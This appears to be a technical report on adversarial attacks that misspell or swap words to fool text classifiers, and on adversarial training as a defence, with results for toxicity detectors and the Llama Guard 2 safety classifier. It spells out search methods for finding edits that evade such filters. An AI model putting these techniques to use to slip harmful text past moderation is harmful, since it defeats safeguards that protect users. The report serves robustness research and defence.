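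Ebrahimi and colleagues tested the attack on a classifier that sorts news items into four topics. The attack could change up to 10% of the characters in each text, and on average it needed to change about 4%. For more than nine in ten items, it made the classifier choose a wrong topic with at least 90% confidence. In one report, about the South African township of Soweto, changing "mood" to "mooP" switched the classifier's choice from world news to science and technology.

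This search was too slow for training, so Ebrahimi and colleagues simplified it. They calculated the gradients once per text, then made the replacements with the highest estimates all at once, changing 20% of the characters. They left out insertions and deletions, which take several times longer to compute, so the training examples contained no added or dropped letters, two of the most common typing errors. The simplified search was also weaker than the one used in testing, and the full attack still often succeeded against the retrained classifier.

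### TextBugger: ranking words and editing the top ones

*TextBugger* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) describes a search that works on whole words. One version uses gradients to find the important words. Another needs only the classifier's output probabilities, so it works with any classifier that provides them, including one that reads subword tokens. In a long text, this second version first scores each sentence separately, discards those the classifier labels differently from the whole text, and starts with the sentence that most strongly supports the current label.

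The program removes each word of a sentence in turn and records how far the probability of the correct label falls. Suppose this probability again starts at 0.90 for the example sentence. Removing "clever" would lower it to 0.62, removing "moving" to 0.71, and removing "ending" to 0.88, while removing any other word would leave it unchanged. These scores, like those in the next table, are invented. "Clever" ranks first, so the program tries several changes to it.

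| Change | Result | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| Delete an inner letter | clver | 0.66 |
| Swap two inner letters | clveer | 0.57 |
| Use a similar-looking or neighbouring character | clevwr | 0.60 |
| Use a word with a similar meaning | smart | 0.84 |

Li and colleagues restrict a fifth change, inserting a space, to words of fewer than six letters because the halves of a longer word might be words themselves. The program keeps "clveer", which lowers the probability most, and then checks that the new sentence is similar enough to the original. The classifier still labels the sentence "positive", so the program goes on to "moving". If the best change there is "movng", and the probability falls to 0.41, the label becomes "negative" and the search stops. The result, "The ending is clveer and movng", goes into the training set with the label "positive". The search has run the classifier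 15 times, once for the original, six times for the removals and eight times for the edits.

TextBugger ranks the words once and never revisits an earlier choice, so it can miss a pair of edits that would work well together. It also tries only one random deletion and one random swap per word. When the early edits fail, it keeps altering more words. *ReinforceBug* (2021), a paper that proposes a rival method, reports that TextBugger changed more than 59% of the words on average, and that in one collection of tweets it altered nearly 98% of the web links. A developer would not want a classifier to treat a broken link as equivalent to a working one. The version in TextAttack, an open-source library of attacks, leaves very common words alone and never edits the same word twice.

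Replacing whole words does not create misspellings, so a developer who wants only misspellings has to switch this change off. It is also the riskiest of the five changes. Li and colleagues found that some measures of word similarity placed "better" among the closest neighbours of "worst", because the two words appear in similar sentences.

### Checking that the label still fits

An altered text is useful for training only if its original label is still correct. Otherwise, training on it teaches the classifier to make mistakes. Searches guided by the classifier are particularly risky because they can change the classifier's answer by changing the text's meaning.

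Developers mostly rely on automatic checks to make sure that a misspelled example still fits its label. One check, used in HotFlip, rejects edits that produce known words. This would stop "clever" from becoming "clover", but not a rating of "10/10" from becoming "1/10" when a zero is dropped. Another check limits the number of edits. Namysl and colleagues assume that readers can still work out the correct label when up to 20% of the characters are wrong, but they did not test this. A third check uses a separate language model to convert the original and altered texts into two lists of numbers, which must be similar. This is less dependable for misspellings than for correctly spelled words, because the model may not recognise a word like "clveer". Grammar checkers don't help, because they would flag the errors the developer wants to keep.

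For a few tasks, checking that a misspelled example keeps its meaning is not enough. Sperduti and Moreo cite identifying a writer's native language, where typing "allñow" for "allow" suggests a Spanish keyboard. If a program adds that error to an English speaker's text, the meaning stays the same, but the text now contains evidence for the wrong label.

The only direct way to test whether altered text keeps its meaning is to ask readers, and most studies that have done this looked at attacks that replace whole words. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, asked people whether the altered text kept the meaning of the original, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). One attack averaged 3.28 and another 2.70, both well below the 4 that the researchers considered acceptable. In one review, "a riveting and surprisingly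 romantic ride" had become "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". Stricter checks raised the ratings for one of the attacks to about 4, but its success rate fell from more than 80% to less than 20%. It therefore produced far fewer examples to train on, 825 from 9,595 film reviews compared with 7,382 for the original attack.

Two later studies measured label preservation more directly, by asking readers whether altered reviews were positive or negative. Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, compared four attack programs with 43 people who tried to fool the same classifier by replacing words. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, showed 378 participants examples from nine attacks, including the same four. The table gives the share of examples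 for which readers chose the original label.

| Source of the altered text | Mozes and colleagues | Dyrmishi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 93% | 85.9% |
| Genetic search | 86% | 84.2% |
| SememePSO | 82% | 63.5% |
| BAE | 82% | 55.4% |
| People | 58% | not tested |
| All nine attacks | not tested | 71.9% |
| Unaltered texts | not comparable | 88.8% |

Length may explain much of the difference between the two columns. Dyrmishi and colleagues used texts of at most 50 words, whereas Mozes and colleagues used IMDB reviews, which are usually longer, so readers have more clues left after a few replacements. Mozes and colleagues also excluded texts that readers rated as exactly neutral. BAE's low score in the later study makes sense because BERT suggests its replacement words, and opposites often fit the same gap. Readers also disagreed with the labels of 11% of the unaltered texts,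 so the alterations account for only about 17 of the 28 percentage points by which the nine attacks fell short.

Mozes and colleagues told human participants to preserve the meaning, but other readers judged that 42% of their successful examples no longer had the original sentiment. The participants saw the classifier's output after every change, and weakening the sentiment was probably the easiest way to change that output. Examples written by people therefore still need to be checked by someone else.

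### What carries over to misspellings

These failures come mainly from replacing one word with another, whereas a misspelling usually leaves the intended word recognisable. Morris and colleagues likewise say that character edits preserve meaning as long as readers can correct them. Limited direct evidence supports this. Ebrahimi and colleagues asked crowd workers to sort 600 news items by topic, half of them altered by HotFlip. Median accuracy was 87.5% on the clean items and 85.7% on the altered ones. Li and colleagues report that readers correctly recognised 94.9% of TextBugger's texts, although those included some word replacements.

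The HotFlip result does not extend to the examples that Ebrahimi and colleagues used for training. Readers judged texts from the attack, which typically changed about 4% of the characters, but the training examples had 20% of their characters changed. These characters were chosen for their importance to the classifier, so they were likely to fall in words that readers also need. News articles also contain many clues to their topic, so readers can tolerate more misspellings in them than in short toxic comments.

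Dyrmishi and colleagues studied how natural adversarial texts seem to people. Participants suspected that a computer had altered 60% of the adversarial texts and 21% of the originals. The researchers left out character-level attacks because, they argued, people notice them easily and spelling checkers can undo them. But readers who notice a typo may not suspect a program, since people often make typos. Participants judged 45% of the adversarial texts in which they saw grammatical errors to be computer-altered, compared with 73% of those in which they saw none. Readers may plausibly also take ordinary misspellings for human errors, but the study did not test this.

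An unnatural training text with the right label does no direct harm, but a developer can train on only so many examples, and the edits that damage a classifier most are not necessarily ones that people make. HotFlip can replace a letter with any other character, so it can produce "mooP", or "llps" for "Alps", which few people would type. It also concentrates on the words the classifier relies on, whereas people misspell words because they are hard to spell or because a finger slips. A developer could restrict the search to recorded misspellings and pick the most damaging one for each text. This would rule out "mooP", but many words have no recorded misspelling, and for many texts none of the permitted edits would fool the classifier.

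## Why attacks can serve as training data, and how the training works

Adversarial training relies on the assumption that a classifier that learns to handle the misspellings that once fooled it will also handle similar ones.

### The argument

The case for the method rests on four premises:

1. An attack can find altered versions of labelled texts that the current classifier mislabels.
2. The alteration does not change the correct label, so each altered text is a new labelled example that cost no human labelling.
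3. These examples come from places where the training set is thin. Clean training texts may contain "clever" hundreds of times and "clveer" never.
4. Training on the examples lowers the loss on them, and because a classifier uses the same parameters for every text, it should also lower the loss on similar misspellings.

A text that the classifier gets wrong also changes the classifier more than one it gets right. In the simple sentiment classifier described earlier, the probability of "positive" is 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). Raising the score s of a positive text lowers the loss at a rate of one minus that probability. The rate is 0.01 for a clean review with a probability of 0.99 and 0.84 for a misspelled one with a probability of 0.16, so the misspelled review has 84 times as much influence on the score at the next adjustment. Ebrahimi and colleagues similarly argue that adversarial examples expose the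 regions where a model performs poorly, and that training on them may even improve its results on clean text.

### Conditions for it to work

Premise 2 fails if an edit changes the correct label, and attacks are more likely than random edits to do this. If one in a hundred permitted edits turns a positive review negative, a random edit will do so about 1% of the time, but an attack may use such an edit whenever one is available.

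Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, reduced this risk by changing only the inner letters of words and leaving alone very common words and words of fewer than four letters. Their attack therefore could not turn "not bad" into "now bad". In a small check, human readers recognized the original sentiment in 48 of 50 misspelled reviews that had fooled a classifier, and in 49 of 50 unaltered reviews.

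When whole words are replaced, looser rules for choosing the replacements can lower accuracy on clean text. *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* (2021) compares two ways of choosing the new words for BERT's training examples. Accuracy on clean IMDB reviews rose from 93.97% to 94.49% with near-synonyms, but fell to 93.05% with words generated by a language model. The paper attributes the drop to replacements that fit the sentence but change its meaning, the problem described earlier for BAE.

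The perturbation set must also include the kinds of errors found in the text the classifier will process in use. Pruthi and colleagues' rules protect the meaning but exclude misspellings such as "rpize" and "prizr", which change the first or last letter. The simplified HotFlip search used in training excluded dropped and added letters. A developer can widen the perturbation set to include such errors, but this makes the search longer and allows more edits that change the label.

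Premise 4 is the least secure, because a classifier can fit the altered texts without learning anything useful about misspellings. The word-level classifier described earlier misclassified the review "A slow but beuatiful film" because it replaces "beuatiful" with its unknown-word symbol. Training on the review with the label "positive" can lower the loss by giving this symbol a positive weight, but "horribel" then gets the same weight because it is replaced with the same symbol. Once the training set also contains misspelled negative reviews, the changes to the symbol's weight largely cancel out, and the classifier has learned nothing about either word.

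A classifier that reads subword tokens can at least distinguish the two misspellings. It may learn that the sequence "be", "ua", "ti", "ful" indicates praise, but this is little help with "supreb" unless it also learns how misspelled words relate to their correct spellings. When Pruthi and colleagues trained BERT on misspelled reviews, it made few errors on the training examples but could not handle attacks on new words.

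Finally, an attacker can look for new errors after the developer has corrected the old ones. A fresh attack, run against the retrained classifier, often fools it at a much higher rate than the old examples do. *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* reports both measures for a BERT classifier trained on IMDB with a word-replacement attack that takes little compute. The retrained classifier correctly labelled 94% of the texts that had fooled the original classifier in a different attack, TextFooler. But a fresh TextFooler attack still succeeded 66% of the time, down from 85%. Fresh runs of the attack used in training succeeded 12.7% of the time, down from 42.9%. Fresh attacks are mainly a concern for spam filters and toxicity detectors.

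### Three training objectives

Random-noise augmentation and adversarial training both use misspelled texts, but they minimise different quantities. Write J(θ; x, y) for the loss of a classifier with parameters θ on a text x with the correct label y, and S(x) for the perturbation set of x. The symbol 𝔼 stands for an average, which in practice the developer takes over the training set. Ordinary training minimises the expected loss on unaltered texts:

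$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[J(\theta; x, y)\right]$$

Random-noise augmentation minimises the mean loss over the altered versions of each text:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\mathbb{E}_{x' \sim S(x)}\, J(\theta; x', y)\right]$$

Adversarial training minimises the expected value of the highest loss in each perturbation set:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{x' \in S(x)} J(\theta; x', y)\right]$$

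*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) formulates adversarial training for images as a min-max problem, a form with a long history in statistics and optimisation. The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation is the training.

Suppose a review has a loss of 0.2, two misspelled copies of it have losses of 0.4 and 1.8, and the perturbation set includes the original. The table shows these losses and the effect of two imaginary adjustments to the classifier's parameters.

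| Parameters | Original | First copy | Second copy | Mean loss | Maximum loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| Adjustment A | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| Adjustment B | 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.65 |

With two possible labels, the classifier is right whenever the loss is below 0.69, the loss when the correct label has a probability of one half. Ordinary training and random-noise augmentation both favour adjustment A, which leaves the second copy mislabelled. Adversarial training favours adjustment B, which gets all three versions right, but it lowers the probability of the correct label for the original from 0.82 to 0.55. The worst-case objective is also harder for a classifier to meet. Mądry and colleagues found that image networks needed considerably more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to classify clean pictures.

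If the maximum loss for a text is low enough, no permitted misspelling of it can fool the classifier. This guarantee covers only misspellings in the perturbation set, and it depends on finding the true maximum. Mądry and colleagues tested their search for the maximum by starting it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The highest losses it reached were always close together, which suggests that much worse distortions are at least hard to find.

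Searches over text offer no comparable assurance. *Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020) argues that adversarial training only approximates the worst case, so a stronger search may still defeat the trained model. It adds that the gradient search used for images is incompatible with subword tokens.

### Why random edits seldom find the worst version

Pruthi and colleagues' rules allow 193 swaps, drops and insertions in an eight-letter word. Such a word has six inner letters, which gives 5 ways to swap two neighbouring inner letters, 6 ways to drop one and 182 ways to insert one (any of 26 letters in any of seven gaps). A text of six such words allows 1,158 single edits and about 559,000 pairs of edits on different words, before duplicates are removed. The rules also allow neighbouring-key replacements, which would add more.

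If 10 of the 1,158 single edits fool the classifier, a random edit has a 0.9% chance of being one of them. A developer who makes eight copies of the text, each with one random edit, has a 7% chance of including at least one that fools the classifier, and would need 80 copies for a 50% chance.

Such rare errors also barely affect the mean loss. If one version has a loss of 1.8 and the other 1,157 each have a loss of 0.2, the mean is 0.201. Correcting the error would lower the mean by only about 0.001, but the maximum from 1.8 to 0.2.

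How rare damaging edits are depends on the classifier. One random edit in six falls in the review's most informative word. A word-level classifier turns almost every misspelling of that word into the same unknown-word symbol, so if one misspelling changes the prediction, nearly all do. Eight randomly edited copies would then include a damaging edit about 77% of the time, so there would be little need to search for one. Subword and character-level classifiers receive a different input for each misspelling. Pruthi and colleagues found these classifiers more vulnerable to attack, which they attributed to the attacker having more distinct inputs to try. Adversarial training should therefore have its largest advantage over random noise with models such as BERT.

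### The training loop

Developers approximate the worst-case objective by alternating between attacking and training:

1. Train the classifier on clean, labelled texts.
2. Attack it on texts from the training set and keep the altered texts that it mislabels.
3. Give each altered text the label of its original and add it to the training set.
4. Train the classifier further on the enlarged set, including the clean texts.
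5. Run a fresh attack on texts kept out of training and measure robust accuracy.
6. If robust accuracy has risen, return to step 2. Otherwise, stop.

Pruthi and colleagues followed essentially this procedure. The measurement in step 5 uses separate texts because a classifier can become robust on its training texts by memorising their misspellings. Repetition matters because retraining changes the classifier's weak points. In the first round, an attack might find "The ending is clveer and movng". After retraining, the classifier may label that sentence correctly but still fail on "clevver" and "mvoing".

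Ivgi and Berant (2021), in *Achieving Model Robustness through Discrete Adversarial Training*, report that developers usually go through the loop only once when using attacks that replace words or characters. They compared this with attacking at every training step, so that each example targets the current classifier. *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* uses a compromise, creating new examples before each full pass through the training set, because its attack relies on other neural networks that compete with the classifier for memory on the same processor.

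Developers also have to decide how many altered texts to mix in. *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* (2018) describes attacking a random 20% of the training data and adding the results to the rest. In Ivgi and Berant's experiments, altered texts made up half of every batch. Developers can also control the balance by multiplying the loss on altered texts by a weight. *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* gives clean and altered texts equal weight and reports that the share of texts attacked makes little difference, and the largest share did not produce the most robust classifier. A developer short of computing time can therefore probably start with a small share, although this evidence comes from word replacements on a single collection of reviews.

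### Small shifts of the word vectors

Some versions of adversarial training do not alter the text at all. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, shifted the vectors that represent the words. Write s for all the vectors of a text, joined into one long list of numbers, and ε for the permitted length of the shift. The shift r follows the gradient of the loss:

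$$r = \varepsilon\,\frac{\nabla_s J}{\lVert \nabla_s J \rVert}$$

For a list of two numbers with a gradient of (0.6, 0.8) and an ε of 0.5, the shift is (0.3, 0.4), and the loss rises by about 0.5. The software then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on both the shifted and the original vectors. It also keeps the word vectors at a standard scale, because otherwise the model could learn vectors so large that the shifts would hardly matter.

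Miyato and colleagues argue that adversarial training differs from training on noise. An average IMDB review in their data has 239 words, each represented by 256 numbers, for a total of about 61,000. The effects of random changes to so many numbers largely cancel out, as they do in images. A random shift would typically change the loss by about 0.4% as much as an adversarial shift of the same length, and half the time it would lower the loss. In their experiments, every version of adversarial training outperformed every version with random shifts.

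However, these results concern accuracy on clean text. Miyato and colleagues say they do not intend the method as a defence, since a shifted vector corresponds to no word and an attacker presumably has no access to the vectors. A shifted vector may not correspond to a typo either. Misspelling "beautiful" replaces one token with several, which shifting a vector cannot do. The new tokens' vectors may also be far from the original one, as the earlier comparison of French misspellings showed. Ebrahimi and colleagues adapted the method to the vectors of single characters and found that it protected a news classifier against their attack much less well than training on HotFlip's misspelled texts did.

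### Penalising different outputs

Another variant adds a penalty when the classifier gives different outputs for a text and its altered copy. Suppose the classifier gives "The ending is clever and moving" a probability of 0.90 for "positive". If it gives the copy with "cleber" 0.35, the penalty is large. If it gives the copy 0.90 as well, the penalty is zero.

Calculating this penalty requires no label. In *Virtual Adversarial Training*, Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017) used it to train on unlabelled examples, searching for the small shift that changes the output most. In the 2016 experiments on text, an early version of this method lowered the error rate on IMDB from 7.39% to 5.91%, using 50,000 unlabelled reviews. The method could in principle also use large numbers of unlabelled comments with computer-generated misspellings.

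The penalty cannot replace the ordinary loss, because a classifier that labels every text positive would incur no penalty. If the classifier mislabels a clean comment, the penalty also encourages it to mislabel the misspelled copies.

### Choosing the hardest realistic errors

The methods above look for damaging changes, whether or not the changes resemble real errors. In *Robust Learning for Text Classification with Multi-source Noise Simulation*, Xu, Ding and colleagues (2021) looked for hard examples among simulations of real errors. They worked at a Chinese education company and wanted to detect figures of speech in essays by primary school pupils. The pupils write by hand, and the software that converts photographs of their pages into text tends to confuse characters that look alike, so its errors differ from typing errors.

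Xu and colleagues used three programs to imitate the conversion errors. The first draws replacements from a confusion matrix, much as Namysl and colleagues did, but for tokens instead of letters. The second finds the words the classifier relies on by blanking out each word in turn, then replaces them only with tokens listed in the matrix. The third is a neural network trained on about 40,000 pairs of correct and converted texts, and it can imitate errors that affect several characters at once. In one real error, a sentence meaning "The tortoise meditated" came out as "Jet black box", apparently because one misread character made the software misread the next.

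Together the programs produced far more examples than the classifier could efficiently train on, so Xu and colleagues selected the hard ones in five steps:

1. Fine-tune the classifier on clean texts.
2. Generate many noisy copies of those texts.
3. Run the classifier on all the texts and record the list of numbers with which it represents each one.
4. Measure the distance between each noisy copy and its original, and keep the share of copies with the largest distances.
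5. Train on these copies and all the clean texts, with a penalty for different outputs, then repeat from step 3.

This differs slightly from adversarial training, because a copy can be far from its original even when the classifier labels both correctly. But it also aims to concentrate training on the errors the current model handles worst.

For the tests, more than 20 people copied sentences by hand, and two commercial systems converted photographs of the handwriting into text. The table gives BERT's F1 scores on text from the less accurate system, which had an error rate of about 6%.

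| Training examples added to the clean texts | Metaphor | Personification | Parallelism |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.838 | 0.777 | 0.659 |
| Random edits | 0.854 | 0.793 | 0.702 |
| TextFooler attacks | 0.852 | 0.797 | 0.725 |
| All simulated errors | 0.852 | 0.793 | 0.719 |
| Hardest simulated errors, with the penalty | 0.871 | 0.817 | 0.753 |

The full method did best on all three tasks. Training on realistic errors without selection worked about as well as training on TextFooler's word replacements, so realism alone does not explain the full method's better scores. However, the scores are based on few examples. Only 48 of about 2,000 test sentences contained parallelism, and the full method found 35 of them, compared with 29 for the classifier trained on clean text.

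It is also unclear how much the selection contributed. Xu and colleagues report that removing the penalty cut the metaphor detection score by about four points, which would put it near 0.83, below the 0.852 achieved with all the simulated errors. Selecting hard examples may therefore help only when combined with the penalty. The same approach could work for typing errors, using recorded misspellings instead of conversion errors, but this experiment did not test that.

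### Computing costs

The attack takes up most of the computing time in adversarial training. Ivgi and Berant measured how much longer training took with different methods. Their attacks replaced words with synonyms and could run the classifier up to 1,000 times per text. Their datasets included SST-2, which consists of single sentences from film reviews, and IMDB, which consists of whole reviews.

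| Method | Training time, SST-2 | Training time, IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1× | 1× |
| Shifts of the word vectors | 1.8× | 1.8× |
| 12 random copies of each text | 6.3× | 11.5× |
| Attack once, then retrain | 5.4× | 60× |
| Attack at every training step | 21.1× | 270.7× |

The attacks in the last two rows use Ivgi and Berant's own search, which can go back to an earlier choice when a promising one doesn't produce a successful attack. The search took much less computation on SST-2, where a typical sentence had only about 28 permitted versions. Searching through misspellings would probably take more computation than this even on short sentences, since a text of six long words already has more than 1,000 single edits.

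The method that needed the most computation was also the most effective, with a robust accuracy of 78.9% on IMDB. Training on the 12 random copies reached 60.1%, compared with 54.3% for attacking once and retraining, and took about a fifth of the time. A single round of attacks is therefore an inefficient use of computing time, at least for synonyms. One likely reason is that it supplies only one altered copy of each text, designed to fool the classifier as it was before retraining.

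Gradients can greatly reduce the computation needed for the search. With a beam of ten versions and ten edits, HotFlip takes about 100 forward and 100 backward passes through the classifier. Testing every possible replacement directly in a text of 200 characters would take about 520,000 forward passes.

Gradients can also speed up attacks on classifiers that read subword tokens, by ranking the words to edit. In *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, this ranking reduced the running time of TextFooler from 17,268 seconds to 8,760. Other simplifications, including a smaller model to check that the meaning had not changed, reduced it to 5,988. The attack could run the classifier only 200 times per text during training, compared with 2,000 times in the tests, so the classifier was tested against a more thorough search than the one that produced its training examples.

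## How much accuracy the training restores against artificial errors

After adversarial training, a classifier correctly handles most of the artificial errors that fooled it before, but it is much less protected against an attacker who searches for new ones. In the HotFlip experiment, which used misspellings, training cut the success rate of new attacks from 98% to 69%. In experiments with word replacements, the reduction ranged from large to none. Accuracy on unaltered text usually changed little, but in one case it fell by 11 percentage points.

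### Stored examples and fresh attacks

Researchers test a retrained classifier with either a static test or a fresh attack. A static test reuses altered texts that fooled the classifier before retraining. A fresh attack searches for new ones, and only this kind of test measures robust accuracy.

Static tests make a defence look better than it is because they contain only texts that the original classifier got wrong. That classifier therefore scores 0%, and almost any change to it will raise the score. Since a text that fools one classifier may not fool another, the retrained classifier may label it correctly without having learned anything about misspellings.

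Experiments with TextBugger, an attack that mostly misspells important words, suggest how large this effect is. The attack succeeded between 83% and 95% of the time against three detectors of toxic Wikipedia comments: a logistic regression, which adds up weights much like the simple sentiment classifier described earlier, and two neural networks, a CNN and an LSTM. The researchers then trained each detector on 20,000 clean and 2,000 altered texts and ran a static test. In a separate test, before any adversarial training, they tried the altered texts made for each detector on the other two.

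| Detector | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Altered texts that fool it after training | Texts made for the other detectors that fool it without training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 88.5% | 86.7% | 27.6% | 21.5–23.7% |
| CNN | 93.5% | 91.1% | 15.4% | 26.9–28.6% |
| LSTM | 90.7% | 92.3% | 11.0% | 32.3–35.6% |

The last column roughly shows how often an altered text fools a detector it was not made for. After adversarial training, the logistic regression did no better than that rate, so its apparent improvement may have little to do with learning about misspellings. The two networks did better, but it is unclear from the published description whether the test texts were among the 2,000 used for training, in which case the scores would partly measure memorization.

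A later experiment shows that a classifier can look robust to stored examples only because they were made to fool other classifiers. Researchers tested Llama Guard 2, a Meta model that screens text for harmful content, on altered texts that had fooled BERT and RoBERTa on ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements about minority groups. Llama Guard 2 had no special defence, yet at most 15% of these texts changed a correct answer into a wrong one. When the researchers ran the attack directly against Llama Guard 2, it succeeded on 1,609 of 2,000 texts, or 80%.

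### Replacing letters

The HotFlip experiment is older and used a smaller model, but it tested the defence with fresh attacks. Ebrahimi and colleagues trained a character-level network on 120,000 news items in four topics. They compared ordinary training with training that added random letter replacements, shifted the character vectors, or added texts altered by the simplified HotFlip search. They then attacked each network on the 7,600 test items, using the full beam search but allowing only letter replacements.

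The last column below is this report's estimate of robust accuracy, based on the assumption that the success rate counts only items the network labelled correctly before the attack.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Success of fresh attacks | Robust accuracy (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.7% | 98.2% | 2% |
| With random letter replacements | 91.4% | 95.6% | 4% |
| With shifts of the character vectors | 92.0% | 87.4% | 12% |
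| With HotFlip texts | 92.4% | 69.3% | 28% |

Training on random replacements barely helped, which fits the earlier calculation that random edits are seldom the damaging ones. Training on HotFlip's texts raised robust accuracy by about 26 points, but an attacker could still defeat the retrained network on more than two-thirds of the items, and Ebrahimi and colleagues call the remaining error unacceptable.

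The rise in clean accuracy is less certain than the gain in robustness. It amounts to about 47 more correct classifications out of 7,600, which could be due to chance. But the experiment rules out a large drop in clean accuracy, even though the training texts were heavily misspelled.

Neither the training texts nor the test included dropped, added or swapped letters. The network also took single characters as input, so the size of the gain may not carry over to models that use subword tokens. Pruthi and colleagues' weak result with BERT gives some reason to doubt that it does.

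### Replacing words

*Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* describes a training method called A2T ("Attacking to Training"), which replaces up to 10% of a text's words with near-synonyms. The new attacks started from 1,000 clean texts in each collection.

The table extends the earlier IMDB results for BERT to Yelp reviews, short film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes, and SNLI, a natural language inference dataset. The attack is TextFooler, which was not used to generate the training examples.

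| Collection | Clean accuracy, before → after | Stored examples labelled correctly after training | Success of fresh attacks, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 94.0% → 94.5% | 94.0% | 85.0% → 66.0% |
| Yelp | 96.3% → 96.7% | 87.2% | 55.9% → 57.9% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 85.4% → 85.6% | 57.6% | 91.6% → 90.6% |
| SNLI | 90.3% → 90.2% | 42.0% | 97.5% → 92.2% |

On Yelp, the retrained classifier correctly labelled 87% of the texts that had fooled its predecessor, but a fresh attack worked about as well as before. The attack's success rate rose by two points, which could be due to chance and is not evidence that training made the classifier more vulnerable. A developer who had tested only on the old texts would have concluded that the problem was nearly solved.

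Training helped more consistently against fresh runs of A2T's own attack. The attack's success rate fell from 53.3% to 15.6% on SNLI, from 25.4% to 11.5% on Yelp and from 20.9% to 13.2% on Rotten Tomatoes. This attack was much weaker than TextFooler, partly because it strictly limited which replacements were permitted. On Rotten Tomatoes, TextFooler fooled the original classifier more than four times as often, so it probably exploited many weaknesses that the training examples did not cover.

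The paper emphasises that its training also protects against other attacks. It reports tests of BERT and RoBERTa with four attacks from other research on four collections, which makes 32 comparisons for A2T. The attacks' success rate fell in 30 of them, but by more than ten percentage points in only nine, seven of which were on IMDB.

Some of the gain also comes from training on more varied text. The paper's comparison model was BERT trained on reviews that software had translated into German and back, whether or not the results fooled the classifier. On IMDB, this training reduced the success rate of A2T's attack from 42.9% to 33.1%, about a third of the reduction from adversarial training. On Rotten Tomatoes, it had almost no effect.

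Attacks that change the meaning of a text can make these comparisons misleading. A2T's near-synonyms fooled BERT more often than RoBERTa, but replacements suggested by a language model fooled RoBERTa more often. The paper attributes this to replacements that sometimes reverse the meaning. If "superb" becomes "dull", RoBERTa may correctly classify the review as negative, but the test counts this as an error because the label is still positive, and it counts a classifier that misses the change as robust.

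Near-synonyms are also not misspellings, so the gap between the static tests and the fresh attacks is more relevant here than the exact percentages.

### Toxicity detectors

The researchers who attacked Llama Guard 2 also compared three defences for BERT and RoBERTa on ToxiGen and Jigsaw, a large collection of online comments written by people. Their attack uses gradients to choose which words to replace and takes the replacements from a language model, so some may change the meaning of the text.

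The first defence was to train with shifted word vectors. The second was to train on attacked texts, with three clean texts for every attacked one. The third, which involved no training, was to switch off two of the language model's many attention heads, which are components that pass information between tokens. The researchers chose the two that seemed to contribute most to the attack's success. Each cell in the table gives accuracy on clean texts, then on attacked texts.

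| Defence | BERT, Jigsaw | RoBERTa, Jigsaw | BERT, ToxiGen | RoBERTa, ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.88% / 0.00% | 94.45% / 0.00% | 82.33% / 0.20% | 86.24% / 0.00% |
| Shifts of the word vectors | 94.96% / 42.74% | 94.89% / 69.01% | 83.16% / 34.96% | 86.90% / 38.67% |
| Training on attacked texts | 88.74% / 65.81% | 83.56% / 59.09% | 82.87% / 45.31% | 86.48% / 58.89% |
| Two attention heads off | 94.71% / 66.00% | 93.89% / 73.14% | 81.36% / 29.10% | 85.52% / 29.78% |

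The zeros in the first row suggest that the test used a fixed set of texts that had fooled the original classifiers. If so, these figures are not robust accuracies, and new attacks would probably lower accuracy further. By these figures, training on attacked texts worked best on ToxiGen, where it did not reduce clean accuracy. On Jigsaw, switching off two heads seemed to work at least as well as either kind of training and barely reduced clean accuracy.

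The Jigsaw result is much less impressive when one looks at toxic and harmless comments separately. Only 7.9% of the clean test comments are toxic, so a program that called every comment harmless would score 92.1%, which is better than either classifier trained on attacked texts. Most of the attacked comments were also harmless comments that the attack had made look toxic, so a defence could score well by answering "harmless" more often.

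The researchers measured the effect of switching off the heads at several ratios of toxic to harmless comments. This lowered RoBERTa's clean accuracy by 1.7 points with 10% toxic comments and by 36.9 points with 90%. The estimates below, calculated for this report from such figures, show the effect on each kind of comment in percentage points, assuming that it does not depend on the ratio.

| Model | Clean toxic comments | Clean harmless comments | Attacked toxic comments | Attacked harmless comments |
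|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | −21 | +1 | 0 | +74 |
| RoBERTa | −41 | +3 | 0 | +97 |

By this estimate, switching off the heads did not help the detectors catch toxic comments that the attack had disguised as harmless, which are the ones a moderator most needs to catch. It also made them miss many undisguised toxic comments. The researchers likewise conclude that these heads detect toxic content, which makes it hard to regard switching them off as a defence. They did not publish the same breakdown for the two training methods, so it is unclear how much of those methods' gains on Jigsaw came from the same shift towards labelling comments "harmless".

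The researchers also report that training with vector shifts collapsed on Jigsaw, but in their detailed figures only accuracy on attacked texts collapsed. BERT's accuracy on these texts rose to 42.74% after three passes through the training data, dropped to 10.93% after the fourth and then stayed at or below about 20%. RoBERTa's fell from 69.01% after the first pass to 12.40% after the second, then recovered to between 23% and 32%. Accuracy on clean texts stayed between about 93% and 95% throughout.

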